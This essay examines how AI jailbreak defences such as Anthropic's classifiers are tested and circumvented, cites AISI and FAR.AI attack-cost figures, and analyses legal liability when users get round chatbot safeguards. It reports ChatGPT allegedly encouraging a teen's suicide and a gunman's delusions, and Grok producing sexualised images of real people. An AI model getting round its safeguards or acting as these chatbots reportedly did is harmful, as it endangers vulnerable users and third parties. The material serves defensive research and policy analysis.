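Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, none of them got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success resulted from a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

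The prototype also refused many more requests than later versions. An improved version raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It stopped over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the 3,000 hours of human effort were spent on the prototype, so they are only indirect evidence about the version that was practical to use.

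By January 2026 attackers had found ways past this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of an updated version found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. One weakness was that the second classifier judged replies without seeing the requests, so a disguised reply could look harmless.

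Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which assesses the request and the reply together. This took 50% more computation, so the researchers added a lighter check in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final design, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already calculates as it writes. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

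The probe passes about 5.5% of real traffic to the second classifier. For those exchanges,

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either check alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes. These are the results for the four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (updated 2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
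|---|---|---|---|
| Updated 2025 design | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final design with probe | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is the clearest improvement, while the evidence on security is weaker because the last figure rests on a single vulnerability. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, and the vulnerability took 30 hours to find. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between tests. No one in this last test found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

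The 2025 design didn't keep working unchanged. Protection improved because Anthropic kept attacking and rebuilding its own defence, which few developers have the resources to do. A developer who rents a protected model benefits without doing this work, but only for the dangers the provider has chosen to cover. These classifiers don't screen for customers trying to talk a chatbot into a discount. The refusal rate is low, but it still means 500 refusals per million requests.

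### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) times its own experts as they attack leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the better-protected model. Davies, the head of AISI's red team, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Even so, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

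The improvement was also uneven. Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A model's general ability was only weakly related to how well it resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, or about a tenth of the variation). Davies attributes the progress to effort and investment. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more resistant, and its protection against weapons questions is a poor guide to its protection against the misuse that worries a shop.

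AISI's more recent results are harder to compare. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in 2026 AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) says that AISI needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. The earlier figure of seven hours was for biology, so the shorter time doesn't show that progress has stopped.

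Attackers' tools improve as well. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool could reduce the hours an expert needs to defeat a model, even if the model hasn't changed.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, measures how much money an attack costs. For *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks and tested them on four models under identical conditions in July. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

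| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Two of these models were therefore vulnerable to combinations of published techniques, while the other two withstood all of them. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing it is no evidence that a model can resist unpublished techniques.

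OpenAI's own comparison has a related weakness. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But according to the system card, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use attacks designed to defeat earlier models, so those models are expected to score lower. Replaying old attacks still shows whether earlier repairs have held. To find out how much harder Astra is to attack, testers have to give attackers time to work on Astra itself, as OpenAI did in its separate tests with adaptive attackers.

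### Few recorded incidents

Prompt injection rarely appears in records of actual harm. OWASP ranked it first for the third time in the 2026 edition of its top-ten list, which drew on thousands of incidents and the judgement of people who work in security. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the list on incident counts alone.

OWASP's explanation is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." By this reasoning, the low count is partly the result of the effort teams put into defence, and a developer who relaxed because of it would soon suffer exploits that raise the count.

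That explanation is plausible, but it would fit any danger that people take seriously, whether or not their efforts were necessary. Few recorded cases could also mean that most manipulation does little damage, as with the Bing Chat leak. Cases may also be undercounted, because a developer may never notice that a prompt has leaked and has little to gain from announcing it. Whoever records the incident may also list it by its result, such as a leak of personal data, rather than as manipulation.

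Misinformation was among the most frequent risks in the incident records but ranked only seventh, which shows how much the experts' judgement affected the ranking. For sensitive information disclosure, which ranked second, the experts' opinion largely matched the records. The two differ on prompt injection, and the records can't show which is right because they include successes but not the number of attempts, so ten recorded successes could come from 100 attempts or from 10 million.

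### Testing the same products again

None of this evidence follows one product over time. AISI and FAR.AI compared different models, and Anthropic compared successive designs under changing conditions. To find out whether defences last, researchers would have to attack the same set of live products every few months, with the same budget of time and money.

In each round, researchers would need to replay the attacks that had worked before, to see whether the repairs had held, and a new team would need to try to invent others. The researchers would record how long the first successful attack took and what the attacker gained from it, and send ordinary requests to check for over-refusal. FAR.AI could repeat its leaderboard tests in this way, but the new team's results would matter more, because providers can prepare for techniques that are already public.

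Both the products and the attackers would change between rounds. Researchers could separate the two effects if providers kept an unchanged copy of each product for them. Suppose experts needed seven hours to defeat a product in January. If they needed two hours to defeat the unchanged copy in July, the attackers would have improved. If the live version took them ten hours that same month, the developer's updates would have more than offset that improvement.

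## Whether a user's misuse excuses the developer

Any of these defences can fail, and sometimes a failure hurts someone. If the injured person or their family sues for compensation, the developer may raise the misuse defence, arguing that it isn't liable because the user broke the rules of use. The developer is then resisting a claim, whereas OpenEvidence brought claims against its rivals. But under an established rule, a maker is responsible for misuse it could have foreseen.

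### Misuse that a maker should expect

American courts worked out this rule in cases about physical products. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove the steering column into a driver's head. General Motors argued that nobody makes cars to collide. A federal appeals court held that collisions are a foreseeable result of ordinary driving, so a manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash.

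In California, where many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are pending, the misuse defence is hard to win outright. Under the state's standard jury instructions, the maker must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Less extraordinary misuse can still reduce the compensation. If a jury put the loss at $1 million and the user's share of the fault at 30%, the maker would owe $700,000.

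Foreseeing a misuse doesn't automatically make a company liable for it. Carmakers know that people speed, but courts don't require them to build cars that can't speed. Courts weigh the danger of a design against its benefits and the cost of a safer one.

Developers can make a good case that a user's misuse should excuse them. A model that can discuss medicines, grief or chemistry with honest users can also help a few people do harm, and nobody knows how to build one that can't. If a product refuses, gives a warning and suggests somewhere to get help, a user who then disguises the request to get an answer has made a deliberate choice. A developer who had to pay for the harm anyway might stop the product from discussing such subjects at all, and honest users would lose a useful service.

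Injured people can use the same facts against the developer. A company that knows its safeguards are imperfect also knows that people will get round them, as AISI's experts did with every system they tested. The developer can change the product, whereas the user may be a child or seriously ill. The developer also writes the terms of use, so if a user's breach were a complete excuse, the company could escape liability for any danger by forbidding the use that causes it.

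Whether a user's misuse excuses the developer depends in large part on how specifically a court describes the misuse. Any developer can foresee that some users will lie about why they want an answer, but it may not be able to foresee the particular series of messages that first defeats a safeguard.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and gave him practical help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

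In their *First Amended Complaint*, the family allege that OpenAI chose to make ChatGPT flattering and human-like and to turn its memory on by default, which made Adam more dependent on it. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software detected signs of danger but never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text. They say that OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to engage with self-harm content until May 2024, and that later guidelines required it to "take extra care".

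The family also criticise how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They cite OpenAI's own report on GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, which found that GPT-4o correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests but 73.5% in longer conversations. They infer that OpenAI had relied on the easier, single-message tests before launch.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI attributed the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. OpenAI said he had broken three rules by using ChatGPT while under 18 without a parent's permission, using it in connection with self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI's lawyers said he had repeatedly disguised his intentions, according to The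 Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. According to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

OpenAI also disputed that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

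The two sides therefore disagree about whether Adam defeated the safeguards or they failed on their own. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and that after many messages ChatGPT might give an answer that went against them. This helps the family, because if it happened to Adam, he needn't have tricked ChatGPT. But the post describes a general weakness, and only the transcripts can show what happened in his conversations. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the family had quoted selectively and that it had given the court the full transcripts under seal.

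OpenAI can present the 100 referrals as repeated warnings, while the family can argue that software able to detect the danger 100 times should have done more than repeat the advice. The family's count of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT is hard to interpret, because a message offering a crisis line would normally mention suicide too.

The rule about parental permission seems a weak basis for calling the misuse "unforeseeable", because a company should expect teenagers to ignore such a rule. OpenAI introduced parental controls after the family sued, which suggests that it could do more than set a rule, though it doesn't prove that the earlier product was defective.

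No court had ruled on these arguments when San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) put Raine and eleven other lawsuits into one coordinated proceeding on 3 February. OpenAI supported the move, and Adam's father opposed it. The judge decided only that the cases were complex enough to manage together, and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. In October, lawyers filed four more lawsuits that they expected to join the proceeding.

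### When the injured person isn't the user

One of the twelve cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. The misuse defence is weaker here because she hadn't agreed to any terms or misused anything. OpenAI can still argue that her son's crime was the real cause, but it can't reduce the compensation by blaming her.

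The son's estate has a separate lawsuit in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let it continue alongside the state case. He observed that whether the model's design caused the mother's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's, but he didn't decide either question.

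Victims of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 make similar claims. Vandana Joshi was the first to sue, in May 2026. Her husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two people killed. The accused gunman, then a student there, has pleaded not guilty. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and helped him plan the attack. In *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*, Gold (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes a system that "stayed in the conversation", accepted his view of things and asked questions that kept him engaged. Joshi says this design created an "obvious and foreseeable risk" to the public.

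Her complaint also relies on context. According to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026), she alleges that anyone who read all the conversations would have realised an attack was coming, but that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots". OpenAI's safety summaries, announced the same month, are meant to reduce such failures.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged anything illegal and says the chatbot gave factual answers available from many public sources. In court, OpenAI has made several arguments for ending the lawsuits before trial.

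A developer may argue that it had no duty to act. People can claim for negligence only if the defendant owed them a legal duty to take care, and courts are often reluctant to impose a duty to prevent someone else's crime. Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* that OpenAI said it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone.

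This argument is weaker when a company's staff already know about a user. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, Altman apologised that OpenAI hadn't alerted the authorities to the attacker's conversations, even though staff had flagged the account. Seven families have sued. In another case, a woman asked a California court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account when it learned of the situation. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing. This temporary order to prevent harm didn't settle whether OpenAI would owe compensation if harm occurred.

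OpenAI also argued, when it asked the court in October to dismiss three of the lawsuits, that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one (Field, 2026). Most American states apply strict liability to defective products, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts have also awarded punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, against makers that knew of a danger and failed to warn users (George Mason University, 2026). If ChatGPT is a service, these rules don't apply, although a victim could still try to prove negligence.

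An earlier case gives the victims some support. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of a chatbot after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in another part of Florida let her claims about the design and the lack of warnings go ahead. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats whether the chatbot was a product as an open question, while Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* reports that the judge rejected the argument that it was only a service. The accounts differ partly because the judge allowed product claims about features such as the lack of age checks, but not about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The case settled before a court could decide whether the features were defective.

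That distinction matters in the Florida State cases. OpenAI can compare itself to a library if the complaint is essentially that ChatGPT gave a criminal some facts, but the comparison fits less well if the complaint is that the software kept a disturbed person talking and never reacted to the whole conversation. OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's reply that the amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. The victims have since amended their complaints, and according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss the amended complaints too.

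### Easy circumvention as a complaint against the company

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had filed a similar lawsuit in June. An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, can sue over harm to the public without representing a particular victim.

The states mainly claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. They also say that OpenAI tested new models too little before release, that it used flattery and imitations of human emotion to keep people talking, and that some of its guardrails are easy to get round. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints, which share the same outside lawyers.

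In Raine, OpenAI cites a user's success in bypassing safeguards as a reason to blame the user. The states treat easy circumvention as evidence that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. If they prove that OpenAI promised protection it knew to be weak, it won't help OpenAI much to argue that users shouldn't have tested the safeguards.

The states also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a condition that endangers the general public. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they want financial penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. They still have to prove their allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, quoted in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, said that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving protections such as parental controls. That is a reasonable reply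 to a claim that every failure proves a defect, but it doesn't answer the claim about advertising.

### Grok and responsibility for images

The misuse defence also appears outside court. In late December 2025, users of X, xAI's social network, began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

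In early January X's safety team announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The company was treating the images as its users' work, which is partly fair because the users chose the victims and asked for the pictures. But unlike someone uploading an existing picture, they needed xAI's software to make theirs.

Regulators directed their demands at the company:

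- India's technology ministry ordered X to review Grok and report within 72 hours on what it had done.
- The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and later opened a formal investigation into whether it had assessed and reduced the risks.
- Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act.
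- California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of such images.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but left the feature available. In mid-January it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and said these measures also applied to paying users.

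None of these regulators accepted punishing users as a sufficient response, though opening an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law, and they weren't deciding who should compensate the victims. X's announcement makes it harder to argue that no practical safeguard was available in December. If a company can introduce a restriction within weeks of a scandal, a court might expect it to have considered that restriction before launch.

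### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive includes rules on foreseeable misuse. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the EU's 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. A substantial update can bring an existing product under the new rules.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. OpenAI would therefore find it harder to argue in Europe that ChatGPT isn't a product. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to private property and data. A company can't use the directive to recover money it lost through an unauthorised discount or a leaked prompt.

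A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Under the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. An assistant that is safe only when everyone obeys its terms could therefore be defective.

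If the product is defective, the effect of the misuse depends on who was responsible for it:

| Cause of the harm, besides the defect | Effect on the maker's liability |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the injured person, such as an attacker who exploits a security weakness | None, although the maker may be able to recover money from that person |
| The injured person's own fault | A court may reduce the compensation or refuse it |
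| Breach of a clause saying that the maker isn't liable | The clause has no effect |

If a user jailbreaks an assistant and uses its help to injure a stranger, the developer can't reduce the stranger's claim by blaming the user. The stranger must still prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect contributed to the injury. If users injure themselves this way, their own conduct can reduce their claim. In both cases, the first question is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. A developer could cite David C's view that nobody can rule out manipulation. A court might accept that people aren't entitled to expect perfection, but they may be entitled to expect defences as good as those of comparable products.

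Courts must also consider any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. Makers of ordinary goods can usually escape liability by proving that the defect didn't exist when they sold the product. A software maker can't use this defence if the defect results from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, while the product is still under its control. A hosted assistant remains under its developer's control as long as people use it.

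A developer who rents a model may share liability with the model provider. If a defect in the model makes the finished product defective, the injured person can claim full compensation from either company.

OpenAI's argument about factual information has a European counterpart. The new directive's preamble says that information isn't a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice decided that bad health advice in a newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that a harmful answer is like that advice. The injured person could reply that a newspaper prints the same text for everyone, while the chatbot's software tailored its answer to this user's conversation. The new directive doesn't clearly resolve this.

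### Rulings that could settle the question

OpenAI has asked the Florida federal court to dismiss the amended lawsuits. If the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, the product claims will fail without any ruling on misuse. If it decides that OpenAI owed the victims no duty, the negligence claims will fail. If it refuses to dismiss the cases, they will continue, but nothing will have been proved against OpenAI yet.

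The coordinated California cases are more likely to test the misuse defence itself. In Raine, a jury might have to decide whether Adam's use of ChatGPT was so extraordinary that OpenAI couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. If it wasn't, the jury might have to decide how much of the fault, if any, was his. A verdict wouldn't bind other courts, but a published decision by the California Court of Appeal, which would hear any appeal, would bind the state's trial courts.

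A social media appeal could also affect these cases. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a young user. The judge accepted that the apps' design had caused harm regardless of their content. Meta expects an appeal court to overturn the ruling. If the court upholds the distinction between design and content, the families suing OpenAI will find it easier to argue that their claims concern how ChatGPT works, not what it is allowed to say.

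In Europe, the Court of Justice would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is information or part of how a product behaves, but a national court can't refer that question until someone sues under the new rules. Any of the American cases could end as Garcia did, with a settlement that compensates the family and leaves the legal question open.

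## Why developers are expected to keep up with best practice

Courts may take years to decide how far a user's misuse excuses a developer. Until then, developers have to choose how much effort to put into defences that will sometimes fail. Public bodies in the UK, the EU and the United States broadly advise them to keep looking for new weaknesses and fixing them for as long as people use the product. Little of this advice is binding, so much of its force comes from the reasoning behind it.

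### The argument for a continuing duty

Suing users is a poor substitute for fixing the product. A lawsuit comes after the harm, reaches only people the developer can identify, and can't make a leaked prompt secret again. A developer can change its product the same day. Kevin Liu's first message to Bing Chat stopped working within days.

Liu then used a different method to get the instructions again, so one repair wasn't enough. Users find new methods, researchers publish new remedies, and old defences stop working. A developer who chose sensible precautions at launch but never reviewed them could be careless a year later, even if the product hadn't changed.

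American negligence law has a formula that makes this last step clearer. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless not to take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts seldom put numbers into the formula, but an invented example shows how the answer can change. Suppose a leak of customers' addresses would do £50,000 of harm, and a round of testing that would prevent it costs £500. If the chance of a leak is 0.5%, the expected loss is £250, and the developer can reasonably skip the test. If someone then publishes a method that raises the chance to 4%, the expected loss is £2,000, and skipping the test is careless. A cheaper test could tip the balance in the same way.

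Developers can't necessarily excuse themselves by showing that their competitors are no more careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios weren't yet standard equipment on tugs.

Both cases concerned losses to other people, and the argument for a duty is weaker when only the developer stands to lose. If a shop's AI assistant gives away too many discounts, the shop pays, and it can decide how much to spend on prevention. The same is mostly true of a leaked prompt, although a developer who wants trade secret protection must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The duty matters most when a manipulated product could reveal another customer's details or help a user injure someone.

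### British guidance and the European standard

*AI Insights*, which the UK government updated in March 2026, states the duty most bluntly: "Failure to adequately protect our users is a breach of duty." The guidance cites no statute or court decision for this, so the sentence is better read as a statement of professional responsibility than as a rule an injured user could enforce.

A system built on a language model behaves consistently only while its parts stay the same, and a new version of the model or the surrounding software can expose new weaknesses. Tests and guardrails rarely transfer fully from one model version to the next, or from one vendor to another. Vendors usually can't fix a model as quickly as ordinary software, because retraining and testing take a long time. The guidance therefore advises teams to automate their tests, keep them up to date, and constantly follow what vendors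 and researchers report about new weaknesses and remedies.

The guidance also describes most vendors' products as "quite resilient" to prompt leaking, which is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' finding that 88.7% of the applications they tested leaked their prompts. The guidance may be referring only to vendors' own products, not to what other people build with them, but a developer shouldn't rely on that reassurance.

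The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more detailed, with 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. The Code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements on anyone who chooses to follow it and "should" for recommendations. It distinguishes companies that create or adapt an AI system from "system operators", which deploy one. A shop that builds its own assistant on a rented model would normally be both.

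Several of the requirements are directly relevant to manipulative users. Companies must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, a term the Code's glossary defines broadly enough to include a customer's carefully worded message. They must review the threats whenever they add or change a setting. They must also manage the risks of functions the product doesn't need. The Code's example is a model that handles several kinds of media in a product that uses only one. A shop's assistant that can write software raises the same problem, because users may try to repurpose the spare ability.

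The Code is less demanding about some of the work that keeps defences current. It requires operators to log what users and the system do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. Companies must rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, but the Code only recommends treating a major system update as a new version that needs fresh security tests. A company could therefore meet every requirement and still fail to notice that an update had weakened its product.

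The government intended the Code to become an international standard, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted one in December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats most of the Code's provisions almost word for word. The standard also builds on earlier guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard.

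National endorsement doesn't make a standard law. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard, which suggests that a company can't use it as automatic proof of compliance with EU law. But a large customer can still write the standard into a contract, and someone suing a developer can cite it as evidence of what careful companies do.

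### Binding rules in the EU

The EU's AI Act goes further by making resilience a legal requirement, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A shop's AI assistant would not normally count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the rule, says that high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", so a single test before launch isn't enough.

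How the rule applies to a product's own users is less clear. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. A job applicant who chats with a recruitment assistant has permission to use it but not to change its rules, so a court could decide either way on whether the applicant is an unauthorised third party. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err, a description that fits direct injection well, whoever sends the message.

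The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so older summaries that give August 2026 as its start date are out of date. Article 15 now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

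Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies from redesigning old products, but it fits badly with a continuing duty to keep up with best practice. Rebuilding an old system's defences might count as a significant change, which would bring the system under all the rules for high-risk products.

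One existing rule comes close to a continuing duty. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers products built for that purpose. It also covers other products if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

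Under the regulation's preamble, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, taking into account the ways users can be expected to get round them. When someone does get round them, the company should take reasonable corrective action. Because the state of the art moves, a safeguard that is adequate one year may be inadequate the next. If the rule had applied when users of X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, xAI would have had to show that its safeguards met this test. However, the rule covers only these images, not jailbreaks in general.

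### The American benchmark

The United States has no comparable general rule, so developers look to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary guidance that many organisations use to manage security risks. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies the framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The first is the most relevant to developers whose users manipulate their products.

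The draft groups the work under the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Only "protect" is mainly about stopping an attack, while the last three are about noticing one and dealing with the results. This matches David C's advice to plan for a model that someone will eventually fool.

KPMG (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on regulation, expects that regulators and others may use the profile as a benchmark of diligence even though it is voluntary. That is plausible, but the profile isn't finished. *Cyber SI Profile*, NIST's page for the project under its new name ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence), says the agency held three working sessions in spring 2026 and is still reviewing comments. Megas and colleagues describe their text as a step towards a first public draft. For now, a court would find firmer guidance in the existing framework,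 although it contains less about AI.

Some legal scholars want governments to do more. Haber's *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, a 2026 article in the Arizona State Law Journal, is mainly about a different problem, the spread of AI errors such as invented citations through law, medicine and other professions. But its proposal has the same structure as the argument for a continuing duty. It adapts a cybersecurity method that assumes full prevention is impossible, and has five stages: prevention, containment, control, mitigation and resilience.

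Prevention includes safeguards against prompt injection, such as filtering inputs and separating the developer's instructions from other text. Because attackers keep changing their techniques, Haber prefers adaptive responses to fixed ones. Haber also doubts companies will do enough voluntarily, since the market often rewards a quick launch more than a careful one. The article gives reasons for regulation but no data on whether these measures would reduce manipulation.

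### A routine for a small developer

A shop with five employees can't run a security department. It can still do the most useful parts of what the UK government recommends, starting with the Code's requirement to keep an inventory. For an AI assistant, the inventory should list everything in the hidden context and record what would happen if a user read it or got round it. A few lines for the outdoor shop might look like this:

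| Item | If a user reads it | If a user gets round it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about tone | Little harm | An odd reply | Leave it in the prompt |
| Discount limit of 10% | Customers ask for 10% | The assistant promises 80% | Enforce the limit in the order system |
| Refund tool | Users learn that it exists | Someone requests a false refund | Cap refunds on the server |
| Suppliers' prices | A rival learns the shop's costs | Not applicable | Remove them |

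Making the table may help more than any later step, because the shop can then remove or limit the worst items before anyone attacks. The same file can record who last changed each item and when. The Code recommends such a log for system prompts, and the log helps the shop trace a new fault to the change that caused it.

Before release, the shop needs two sets of test messages. The first should cover the four kinds of manipulation: leaking the prompt, getting forbidden offers, jailbreaking and repurposing. Some of these attempts should run over many turns, since manipulating the British shop's chatbot reportedly took an hour. The second set should contain ordinary questions from real customers, including innocent ones about the shop's rules. Because a model's answers vary, the shop should send each message several times.

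A clean result means less than it seems to. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that is still reasonably consistent with the result (at the usual 95% level) satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3%, and after 300 it could be 1%. The shop's test can find serious weaknesses but can't rule out rare ones, so the limits in the order system matter even if every attempt fails. The Code also recommends independent testers with relevant skills. A small company might pay for a day of their time before giving the assistant access to money or personal data.

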